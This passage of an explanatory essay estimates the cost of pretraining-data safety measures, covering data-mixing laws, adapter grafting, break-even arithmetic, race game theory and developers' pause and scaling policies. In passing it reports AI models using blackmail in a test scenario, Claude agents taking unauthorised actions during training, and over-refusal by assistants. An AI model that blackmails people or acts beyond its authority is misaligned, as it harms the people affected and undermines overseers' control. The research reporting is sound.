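Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, propose this law:

*L* = *E* + 1 / (*C*₁*h*₁^γ₁ + … + *C*ₖ*h*ₖ^γₖ) + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

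*L* is the loss on one test text, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The training text comes from *k* domains, such as code or web pages, and *h*ᵢ is the share from domain *i*. Fitting the law to the small models, separately for each test text, sets the other terms. *C*ᵢ and γᵢ describe how much domain *i* helps with the test text, *A*, *B*, α and β describe how fast the loss falls as *N* and *D* grow, and *E* is a constant.

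If two models have the same size and amount of training, the last two terms cancel when we subtract one loss from the other. The law therefore predicts that changing the mixture raises the loss by the same amount at every scale. Undoing that rise takes a larger percentage increase in compute for a large model, because its loss is closer to the floor. A more flexible version of the law lets *A* and *B* depend on the mixture too.

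As an invented example, suppose the safety documents don't help at all with a science test, and ordinary text has *C* = 2 and γ = 0.5. Replacing 1% of the text with safety documents would raise the mixture term from 0.5 to about 0.5025. For a model with a loss of 2.5, that is a rise of 0.1%, which would take about 2% more compute to undo at the exponent of 0.05 used earlier. Replacing 5% would raise the loss by 0.5% and take about 11% more compute to undo.

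Shukor and colleagues fitted the law to models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on mixtures of seven kinds of text, and then used it to predict the losses of models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The average error was 0.3% on C4, a collection of web pages, 1.2% on computer code and 4.5% on Wikipedia. These errors are small enough for choosing a general mixture, but even the smallest is three times the rise in loss that a 1% dose caused in the example. The fifth step therefore compares two trained models. An error that affects both predictions equally cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

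The sweep takes a modest amount of compute. Shukor and colleagues used about 2.5 × 10²² operations on 160 combinations of model size and mixture. By the usual rules of thumb, that is about 2.4% of the compute used to pretrain Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model. A safety sweep of five proportions at four sizes has only 20 combinations, so with similar models it would take about 0.3% of Olmo 3's pretraining compute. Shukor and colleagues also kept the learning rate constant, so they could treat the loss at many points in one run as the final loss of shorter runs.

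### What the forecast can miss

Safety documents typically make up a smaller share of the training text than any domain did in those experiments. Each domain made up at least 10%, whereas Tice and colleagues' documents about AI made up about 1%. At such small shares, the effect may not change smoothly with the amount of data. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) describes thresholds in both model size and mixing ratio at which a model goes from learning very little of a body of facts to learning most of it. The threshold ratio is related to model size by a power law. A 1% share that has no effect on a small model could therefore still affect a large one. In the crew task, midtraining likewise worked only on the larger models.

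The law also assumes unlimited fresh text from every domain. A developer with a small set of safety documents would have to repeat them, and the model might start to memorise them. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) extends mixing laws to this case. It fits one power law to the loss on the training documents, which keeps falling with repetition, and another to the gap between that loss and the loss on unseen documents, which keeps growing. Their sum, the predicted loss on unseen documents, can fall and then rise, so a few pilot runs can indicate when more repetition would start to increase it.

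Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, offer a theory of why mixing laws work at all. They assume that a model has room for a limited number of skills and learns the most common ones first. If it learns the skills of one domain down to rank *x*, the skills it hasn't learned add a loss of

*c* × *x*^(−*b*)

where *c* and *b* are constants for that domain. Different domains share common skills, such as grammar, but have their own rare ones, which compete for the remaining room. The model also learns a skill less accurately if it sees fewer examples of it. With these two effects, Dai and Zheng fitted measured losses better than earlier laws did, using fewer adjustable terms. They also found good mixtures for larger models from the results of smaller ones.

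If adding safety documents mostly displaces rare, specialised knowledge, a developer who measures loss only on ordinary web pages would underestimate the harm to capabilities. The test texts should therefore include specialised subjects that customers care about.

Anyone who chooses a data mixture using small models also assumes that the best mixture for a small model is close to the best for a large one. In their survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) warn that small stand-in models inevitably introduce some bias, and that results often transfer poorly to other data, models and test sets.

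Even an accurate forecast of loss doesn't determine how well a model will do on benchmarks. Shukor and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model on the mixture with the lowest predicted average loss, and another on the mixture with the lowest predicted loss on OpenHermes, a small dataset of the kind used to train assistants. The first scored 32% on MMLU and the second 37%, so the choice of text used to measure loss mattered more here than the accuracy of the scaling law.

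Nobody has shown that mixing laws can predict safety after post-training, partly because a benefit can stay hidden until someone fine-tunes the model again. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) demonstrates this with text about music. Adding more of it to pretraining hardly changed the loss on music right after post-training, but the models pretrained on more music retained it better after further fine-tuning on chemistry. With the total amount of music text fixed, moving more of it into pretraining made the immediate result worse and the later result better, so a developer who looked only at the immediate loss would have rejected the more durable option.

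To learn about safety, the developer therefore has to put the small models through post-training and some benign fine-tuning, then test how they behave. Even this gives only a rough idea of how a large model will behave. For example, a developer who tested early reflections only on the smaller of Minder and colleagues' two models would have seen little benefit in moral dilemmas and might have abandoned the method.

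### Changing the weight instead of the mixture

A sweep of proportions can also make the tax look larger than it has to be, because it leaves out another setting. The share of a domain determines how much of it the model sees and also how strongly it influences training. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, separate the two by multiplying each domain's loss by a weight. In its simplest form, one training step changes the parameters by

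−η × (*m*₁*w*₁*g*₁ + *m*₂*w*₂*g*₂ + …)

where η is the learning rate and, for each domain, *m* is its share of the text, *w* its weight and *g* the gradient of its loss. Ordinary training sets every weight to 1.

The models had 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on 26.25 billion tokens of general knowledge and 3.75 billion tokens of mathematics, with only the order and the weights varied. The last row uses LARE, which sets the weights automatically during training.

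| Training | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge first, then mathematics | 29.5% | 36.6% |
| Mathematics first, then knowledge | 31.8% | 0.8% |
| Mixed throughout, equal weights | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Mixed throughout, double weight on mathematics | 32.3% | 38.6% |
| Mixed throughout, LARE | 32.2% | 39.8% |

Doubling the weight on mathematics improved both scores without additional text. Both scores were also better than the best reached at any point in the two runs that used one subject at a time. Changing the mixture at equal weights gave a worse trade-off over most of the range, although a half-and-half mixture remained competitive for a developer who cared mostly about mathematics.

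Li and colleagues explain why this can happen with a proof for a simplified regression problem with two unrelated domains. Each domain has its own best learning rate, and changing the weights is equivalent to giving each domain a separate rate. No mixture with a single shared rate can match the separate rates on both domains at once.

LARE makes each domain's weight proportional to one over the square root of its recent loss, then rescales the weights so that they average 1. In training on 240 billion tokens that also included code, LARE raised GSM8K from 29.7% to 46.8% and MMLU by 0.8 points. Most of the figures come from single runs. The gains in mathematics are too large to be chance, but the gains of under a point on MMLU could be.

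For safety, reweighting might let a developer get more out of a small set of documents instead of writing more. Rathi and Radford's loss masking already goes to the opposite extreme by giving medical words a weight of zero. But Li and colleagues did not evaluate safety, and a model's values may not respond to extra weight as its arithmetic does. LARE might also emphasise machine-written documents more than the developer wants, because it gives more weight to text that the model predicts easily, and these documents tend to be easy to predict. A developer could try two or three fixed weights in the sweep, which would require two or three times as many pilot runs.

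### Testing documents on a finished model

Grafting, which also appeared in the crew experiment, is a quicker way to test documents meant for midtraining. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) study it as a way to preview midtraining in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*. They train the base model on the documents, usually storing the resulting change as an adapter (a small set of extra parameters), and then add that change to an assistant that has already been post-trained.

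Grafting avoids repeating post-training for every new set of documents. Training the finished assistant directly on the documents does more damage than grafting does. When the documents contained invented companies and people, models trained directly on them also began to treat unrelated fictions as real. On average, Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real after direct training, 25% after grafting and 1% before either.

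To check how well grafting imitates real midtraining, Nutter and colleagues midtrained a 14-billion-parameter model on documents about an AI that cares about animals, then post-trained it on 200,000 examples. A control model was midtrained on ordinary text and given the same post-training. They made two more versions from the finished control, one by grafting the change onto it and the other by training it directly on the documents. The behaviour score measures how strongly the model expresses concern for animals, from 0 to 100. The last column is the average score on tests of knowledge, science, instruction following and tool use.

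| Version | Behaviour score | GSM8K | Capability average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 29 | 82% | 38% |
| Real midtraining | 46 | 92% | 39% |
| Graft | 72 | 65% | 42% |
| Direct training of the assistant | 66 | 3% | 38% |

The graft correctly predicted that the documents would change the model's behaviour, but it overestimated the change by a factor of two and a half. It was less reliable at predicting capability loss. On GSM8K, it showed a 17-point loss, whereas real midtraining produced a 10-point gain.

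The same exaggeration appeared at 120 billion parameters, in a test on one of the constitutional models described earlier. After SFT, the control used blackmail in 37% of trials, the midtrained model in 31.5%, and the grafted model in only 1.2%. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 45%, 32.5% and 0.2%. This is probably because post-training weakens some of what the model learned in midtraining, while the graft is added after post-training.

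Grafting is therefore useful for choosing between sets of documents, but not for estimating how much the real intervention will change safety or capability. It can also miss an effect. Training directly on chats containing bad medical or financial advice made about one in six answers misaligned, but the graft had almost no effect until the researchers multiplied its strength by 2.5 or 3. Grafting also can't predict the effects of a filter, because it works by training on text rather than withholding it.

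One adapter can work with many models, though. Nutter and colleagues trained an adapter on Olmo 3's base model and added it to checkpoints from every later stage of both the Instruct and Think versions. It did little or no harm to the consistency of the model's preferences at any checkpoint. A developer could use the same adapter to check a new release, or even ship the model with the adapter added if the drop in scores on tests like GSM8K was acceptable.

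### Adding up the bill

The cost of a data-level intervention has a certain part and an uncertain part. The developer always pays to generate or filter the text, and may also have to repeat some of the run if the result is bad. Against this, each assistant built on the base model may need less safety work in post-training. With every amount as a percentage of the cost of one pretraining run,

*releases to break even* = (data work + chance of repeating × share repeated) / saving per release

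In this illustrative example, a full pretraining run costs 100 units and the data work costs 1. A 5% chance of having to repeat the whole run adds an expected cost of 5, which brings the bill to 6. Each release saves 1.5 in post-training, so the developer breaks even at the fourth release. If repeating the last tenth of training is enough to fix a mistake, the expected cost of repetition falls to 0.5 and the bill to 1.5, so the developer breaks even at the first release.

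The next table shows where the break-even point moves, from a starting value of 4, when one input is halved or doubled.

| Input | Halved | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Data work (1) | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Chance of repeating the run (5%) | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Saving per release (1.5) | 8 | 2 |

The saving per release changes the answer most and is the hardest to estimate. For Olmo 3, SFT and DPO together took less than 2% as much compute as pretraining, so a saving of 1.5% would mean eliminating most of that compute. Reinforcement learning took about 9% as much. If safety accounted for 5% of that, as it did in the reinforcement learning of Beam's alignment teacher, removing it would save about 0.5% per release, and breaking even would take about 13 releases. A developer that relies more on post-training, or pays experts to write and check safety examples, could save more. An intervention that doesn't replace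 any post-training never breaks even, so the developer has to justify it by the extra safety alone.

The chance of having to repeat the run matters nearly as much, and the developer has more control over it. A pilot sweep that uses 0.3% of a run's compute and lowers this chance from 5% to 4% saves an expected 1% of that compute. Saving checkpoints or introducing the documents late reduces how much of the run the developer has to repeat, though a late checkpoint doesn't help if a filter was too strict from the start.

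Data work matters less unless it takes an unusually large amount of compute. A figure of 1 is realistic for a filter, since O'Brien and colleagues' filter took 0.83% of training compute. Minder and colleagues' reflections would take about an eighth of the compute for a run at Olmo 3's scale. With a figure of 12.5 for data work and the other figures unchanged, breaking even would take 12 releases.

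The formula leaves out lost capability, but the developer can add the compute needed to recover it. If the sweep predicts that the base model needs 3% more pretraining to match the baseline, the bill rises from 6 to 9, and breaking even takes six releases instead of four. The developer does this extra pretraining only once, because every release builds on it. Any capability that the lighter post-training preserves would count as a saving.

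The developer has to guess the number of releases, because it invests before knowing how long the base model will remain useful. OpenAI's long use of GPT-4o's base model would have allowed four releases. A company that replaces its base model after two releases would recover only half the bill in the example.

### What a percentage of a frontier run is worth

Estimates for the largest training runs range from hundreds of millions of dollars to several billion. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, cost about $490 million. One of its two methods spread the price of the chips over their useful life and added the cost of 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. If that trend has held since Grok 4, a leading run at the end of 2026 would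 cost nearly $3 billion.

Other figures suggest this extrapolation is possible but uncertain. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database, which as of July 2026 was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4. The database has cost estimates for only some models, so it may be missing the most expensive ones. Jeetu Patel, the president of Cisco, gives a higher figure in an August 2026 Chinese financial news item, 华尔街见闻's *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时*. He said a frontier model costs $3 billion to $5 billion to train and is out of date within months. He did not explain what the figure includes, and Cisco has an interest in the subject because it sells networking equipment to data centres.

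For a $490 million run, the illustrative bill of 6% would be about $29 million. For a $3 billion run it would be $180 million, of which $30 million is data work and $150 million is the expected cost of repeating the run. The $150 million is an average, because the developer will most likely not have to repeat the run, but if it does, it will pay another $3 billion, which a smaller company might not be able to raise.

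These sums are small compared with what the leading companies spend on computing overall. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs accounted for about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, models that were never released and other research. At OpenAI's ratio, a bill equal to 6% of the cost of the final runs would be about 0.6% of R&D compute spending. Pilot sweeps for safety would be a minor addition to the experiments these companies already run.

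Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, $180 million is less than two days' spending, while repeating a $3 billion run would cost about four weeks' spending.

Compute is only part of the cost of development, however. In an older study of frontier models, Epoch AI attributed 29% to 49% of development costs to research staff, nearly all of the rest to hardware, and 2% to 6% to energy. Safety work on data may need a particularly large share of staff time, because experts have to decide what a filter should remove and check what the synthetic documents teach. Post-training examples need expert review too, so a developer should include salaries and expert fees in both the pretraining and post-training estimates.

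## Whether a developer facing competitors would accept the cost

A few per cent of the cost of a training run is a small expense for a company that spends billions of dollars a quarter on compute. But a developer with rivals also has to consider that the same compute could have gone into a stronger model or an earlier release. Game theory offers a way to work out when competition reduces safety work, and the answer depends heavily on the size of the alignment tax.

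### Two models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, it values that outcome at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much it minds losing. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

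The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth *se*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and it has now made those wins riskier, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when

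*s* = µ / (*en*)

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses full safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the case where each team knows only its own capability and the case where all capabilities are public. The table shows the probability of disaster in four situations, calculated with their formulas.

| Teams | Rivalry *e* | µ | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | All public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
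| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

In this model, a disaster is more likely when there are more teams, when their rivalry is fiercer, and when they know more about capabilities. When capabilities are public, the leader takes risks only if the runner-up is close. With a lead of Δ, it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, where *e* is the intensity of the rivalry, or full safety if Δ is at least *e*.

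The value of µ also depends on the alignment tax. Full safety always lowers the score by 1, so µ is the spread of capabilities measured in units of the tax. A method that cuts the tax to a quarter has the same effect as raising µ from 1 to 4, which in the public case lowers the risk for two bitter rivals from 67% to 23%. It also follows that a leader will accept any safety measure that uses up no more than its lead, so even at the fiercest rivalry, a developer two months ahead would accept a two-month delay.

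These results depend on the assumption that the first powerful AI decides the whole competition. If customers instead switch to a better product every few months, a developer that loses one round can return in the next, and a short delay costs it some sales. The model also assumes that safety always slows a team down and, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, that a disaster hurts every firm equally.

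Another race model, *To regulate or not* (2019), places the risk on the developer that ignores safety, while careful developers give up some of their payoff and move more slowly. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) keeps the risk shared and reaches a bleaker conclusion than Armstrong and colleagues. In its model, developers deploy early if the winner's advantage is large enough, however terrible the catastrophe would be.

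Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let developers choose how much compute to buy and how to divide it between performance and safety. With *X*ₚ for the compute spent on performance and *X*ₛ for the compute spent on safety, the model sets

performance: *p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^β

safety: *s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^α × *p*^(−θ)

The other letters are constants. *s* is the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, so a value of 9 means 9 to 1, or a 90% chance. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance. In the main version, any developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins, and every developer suffers from it.

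Jensen and colleagues treat θ as the size of the safety tax. More precisely, θ controls how fast the tax grows, because a developer that improves performance *p* has to raise *X*ₛ in proportion to *p*^(θ/α) to stay equally safe. They computed the equilibria numerically and found that, for two identical developers, cheaper compute makes the race more dangerous if θ is greater than α/β and safer if θ is smaller.

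Suppose that α and β are both 0.5 and that each developer quadruples its compute for both purposes. At θ = 2, the odds of safety halve, so a 90% chance of avoiding disaster falls to 82%. At θ = 0, the odds double and the chance rises to 95%. A tax that is small today could therefore become a problem if it grows quickly with capability. Pretraining filters seem unlikely to have this problem, unless larger models turn out to need stricter filtering.

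In the model, disaster is also less likely when one developer has a clear lead. If a government makes compute cheap enough for one developer, that developer can win comfortably while spending heavily on safety, and the risk of disaster falls towards zero. A small subsidy can do harm, because it may only intensify the race. When better performance makes safety much harder, helping the more productive developer is usually better than helping a weaker one catch up, since evenly matched rivals spend less on safety.

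Jensen and colleagues assume that compute is the only input and that all developers choose at the same moment, so none can adjust after seeing a rival's product. The assumption about timing fits pretraining better than post-training, which a developer can revise after a rival's release.

### When rivals can rely on each other

Developers might avoid a race to the bottom by each keeping up its safety work on the understanding that the others will too. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, worked out when this is rational. They consider two companies, each of which either cooperates, by maintaining an acceptable level of safety work, or defects. A company's payoff is *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects alone and *d* if both defect. If it expects the other to cooperate with probability *p*, it should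 cooperate when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

A developer has more reason to cooperate if it trusts the other company more, does better when both cooperate, loses less by cooperating alone, gains less by defecting alone, or does worse when both defect.

For example, let *a* = 4, *b* = 0, *c* = 3 and *d* = 2. The company should then cooperate only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will. If a lower-tax safety method raises *b* to 1, the company needs to be only more than half sure. But if skipping safety would win so many customers that *c* rises to 5, the company should defect even if it is certain that its rival will cooperate. Reducing the tax therefore makes companies more willing to pay it, so Christiano's two ways of dealing with the tax support each other.

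Companies find it harder to cooperate when competition is close, because each gains more by defecting. Cooperation is easier when they compete repeatedly, since a company that cuts corners now can expect its rivals to do the same next time. Companies also need evidence of what the others are doing. The nuclear power industry has its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which observers generally consider more successful than the chemical industry's self-regulation programme. Askell and colleagues suggest that this may be because a government regulator can monitor the nuclear scheme and impose penalties.

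Being first to market may not be worth much, because a company that enters later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Where latecomers gain a lot this way, a developer loses little by spending a few extra weeks on safety.

### Turning compute into days

To compare an alignment tax with a developer's lead, we can convert extra compute into time. Suppose that the compute a developer uses for training grows by a factor of *G* each year, and that a safety measure means it needs a fraction *x* more compute for the same capability. The delay in days is

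365 × ln(1 + *x*) / ln *G*

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table shows the result for two assumed growth rates.

| Extra compute | Where the figure comes from | Delay at fourfold growth | Delay at twofold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83% | The full *Deep Ignorance* filter | 2 days | 4 days |
| 5% | Illustration | 13 days | 26 days |
| 12.5% | Writing reflections for a run like Olmo 3's | 31 days | 62 days |
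| 22% | Undoing a 1% rise in loss, in the earlier example | 52 days | 105 days |

If compute grows more slowly, the developer waits longer for the extra compute needed to offset the same tax. If the 22% were instead a reduction in effective compute, the developer would need 28% more compute to offset it, and the delay at fourfold growth would be 65 days.

Developers also learn to use compute more efficiently, which shortens the delay. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, illustrates this with a year in which compute and efficiency each improve threefold, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that rate, a 5% tax takes 8 days to make up and a 22% tax takes 33 days. A large company could avoid some of the delay by taking compute from its experiments, since the final run uses only a small part of its research budget.

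Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that frontier AI companies in the US are "rarely more than a few months apart". If the leader is three months ahead and compute grows fourfold a year, a 5% tax uses up about a seventh of its lead and a 22% tax more than half. A developer only one month ahead would lose its lead to the 22% tax but not to the 5% one. Amodei runs one of the competing companies and was explaining how much it had given up, so his estimate is not neutral. Still, the two days lost to the filter would be minor under almost any estimate of the gap.

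The table leaves out the time it takes to build and test a filter, and the delay if a training run has to be restarted. For Olmo 3's larger model, repeating the base model's training would have added about 47 days.

### Paying before the product exists

A developer has to choose its pretraining data before it knows how good its rivals' next models will be. If a rival then releases something better, the developer can relax its refusal training within days, but it can't restore knowledge lost to data filtering without more training on the text it removed.

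This can lead a developer to reject a measure at pretraining that it would accept in post-training, even if the cost is the same. Suppose a safety measure is worth 3 to the developer and costs 2 if its rivals do something similar. The developer thinks there is a 25% chance that they won't, in which case it would lose customers and the cost would be 10. Committing in advance has an expected cost of 4, more than the measure is worth, so the developer declines. If it could wait and drop the measure whenever rivals skipped theirs, it would have a 75% chance of gaining 1 and would lose nothing otherwise, so it would accept.

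Outsiders also find it hard to tell whether a developer has filtered dangerous material out of its pretraining data. Anyone can see a chatbot refuse to help with a weapon, but the model may refuse because it lacks the knowledge or only because it was trained not to share it. To find out which, a tester would have to get past the refusal training, for example by fine-tuning the model. Customers are therefore unlikely to reward a developer for careful filtering or punish one for skipping it. As Askell and colleagues note, buyers who can't assess a system's risk can't adjust what they pay for it, and regulators who can't assess it may be too strict or too lenient. Rivals have the same difficulty, so they have little reason to trust one another's promises to filter pretraining data.

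However, a measure that is hard to withdraw is also hard to abandon under pressure. In the example, the developer with the flexible measure drops it when rivals are careless, which is when the public most needs a careful developer. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reach their dangerous equilibrium gradually, with each one cutting safety a little in response to the others. A developer with a finished base model can't weaken its pretraining filter until the next run, whatever happens in the weeks before release.

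A developer also does the data work only once for each base model, while safety post-training can delay every assistant built on it. Customers soon notice over-refusal and complain about it, which gives a developer a commercial reason to weaken post-training, but few would notice that a model knows little about making viruses more dangerous.

### When safety pays for itself

If a safety measure made the model better, developers would adopt it without any agreement with their competitors. The essay *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that such measures exist. It draws partly on a survey of over a hundred alignment researchers, about 65% of whom disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive.

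The essay's main example is RLHF, which makes models less toxic and much more useful. All the leading companies adopted it, probably for commercial reasons. The essay also cites OpenAI's o1, which improved at reasoning and became harder to jailbreak. But better reasoning doesn't reliably improve safety. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, reasoning training made the model much more likely to give harmful answers.

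A reply to the essay objects that RLHF serves two aims at once, because raters tend to reward answers that are both helpful and harmless unless told otherwise. If the developer told them to consider only helpfulness, the model would probably become even more capable, so the harmlessness training has a positive tax. Another reply points out that even a method that improves capability involves a tax if the developer could have gained more by spending the money elsewhere. The essay responds that some alignment methods might be the most cost-effective way to improve certain capabilities.

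The objection about RLHF is persuasive if we compare a model with the same model minus its safety measure, and it also applies to changes in pretraining data. When filtered or rewritten text improved a model, the gains probably came from extra text on other subjects, restored facts or cleaner writing. A developer interested only in capability could look for the same gains without the safety content.

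A safety measure may still pay for itself through sales. Jensen and colleagues allow θ to be zero or negative where the market accepts only safe products, and give self-driving cars as an example. Companies that let AI agents handle their email or code may also come to demand honesty, but they would first need a way to check it.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes another possible benefit, in hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

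The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is less convinced. Recruits may name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give other companies a false idea of its importance. A safety-minded company that competes for the lead also speeds up the race, and Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards far too low to justify that. Amodei acknowledges that leading gives a company more influence over the others but also accelerates the field.

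For pretraining data, this effect requires publicity, because recruits have to know about a filter to admire it. A developer that publishes its methods also makes them cheaper for others to adopt, as Maini and colleagues did by releasing their rewritten text. The developer gives up little by publishing if it wants its rivals to accept the same loss of capability.

### What developers have done

Anthropic trains its production models on synthetic documents about good conduct, which is the clearest example of a company using safety text before post-training. It has also experimented with a filter for weapons knowledge, but this doesn't show that its products use one.

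OpenAI has tested similar documents in midtraining. It said it chose that stage because such interventions are "easier to derisk than pretraining interventions and therefore more likely to be adopted". This fits the argument about timing, but OpenAI was referring to the risk of a failed run and didn't mention rivals. Its documents also brought no consistent benefit on its realistic tests, which was reason enough not to use them in that form.

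A company can also accept a delay to make time for safety work. In November 2026, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. According to Lotz, it did so mainly to allow time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. No security incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic said it would wait longer if necessary.

If compute grows fourfold a year, a six-week delay is equivalent to a tax of about 17%. Anthropic therefore accepted a delay more than three times as long as a 5% tax would cause, before it had a product to sell. It is unclear from the announcement whether the company changed the pretraining text, or how much of the delay was for alignment and how much for security. A company willing to start late might also still refuse to accept a weaker model.

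Other delays came later in development:

- After its agents took unauthorised actions, Anthropic stopped using higher-risk reinforcement learning environments on unreleased models for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Most of this training had resumed by September. OpenAI also paused some model work over safety concerns.
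- Amodei said that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months, as Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports.
- Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work can keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.
- Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Lotz reports that the company describes this waiting period as experimental.

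A company can end any of these pauses when it likes. The 14-day wait is about as long as the delay from a 5% tax, which suggests that at least one leading developer would voluntarily accept a tax of that size.

These decisions came when a slowdown had unusual support. In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Leaders of other large AI companies joined the call (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). If several companies would prefer a slower race, they can gain by cooperating, but each still needs to know that the others are slowing down. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions (Fortune, 2026).

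### Promises that depend on rivals

The original version of Anthropic's safety policy set levels of capability and the protections each would require, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Anthropic once promised to stop development and deployment if it couldn't put the next level's protections in place before reaching that level.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped that promise. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research. It says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough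 to prepare for.

The version in force since July 2026 contains three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, such as one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

- **A clear lead.** If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
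- **Careful competitors.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a similarly strong argument, Anthropic will at least match their overall protection and delay as needed to do so.
- **A better safeguard elsewhere.** If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost, it will make a serious effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

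These commitments don't cover a close race against a careless rival, which is the most dangerous situation in Armstrong and colleagues' model when capabilities are public. In that case the policy says only that Anthropic would strongly consider a pause. If leading companies are rarely more than a few months apart, Anthropic may seldom have the clear lead that the strictest commitment requires.

The commitment to match better safeguards also works less well for pretraining data than for post-training. If a rival demonstrated a better filter, Anthropic could copy it cheaply but would need a new pretraining run to use it. Since the policy doesn't require a delay in this case, Anthropic would probably not apply the filter until it trained its next base model.

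### What outsiders could ask about the data

According to GovAI, company policies of this kind served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry mostly describe a result and leave the method open. For chemical and biological weapons, a developer should make a strong argument that access to its model won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Evidence from a pretraining filter could be part of that argument. But Anthropic's listed protections for its own models against ordinary chemical and biological weapons include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, access controls, rewards for finding jailbreaks, and security against theft, none of which changes the training data. A rule based on results would let each developer choose the stage at which safety measures reduce capability least, which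 would often be post-training if the model stays on the company's servers.

The policy does cover training data in its plans for AI systems that can automate research. Anthropic intends to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for problems, including training data that conflicts with its constitution for how its models should behave. This would help catch contradictory examples like those that weakened safety training in the work by Baines and colleagues.

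Outside inspectors could make data-level safety measures easier to trust. Amodei's proposals for US legislation include evaluators who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some. An evaluator with access to the training records could check whether the company used the filter it described, which is hard to establish by talking to the finished model. Competitors would then have more reason to believe one another, and regulators could ask about pretraining without making the training method public.

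### How much of this is due to competition

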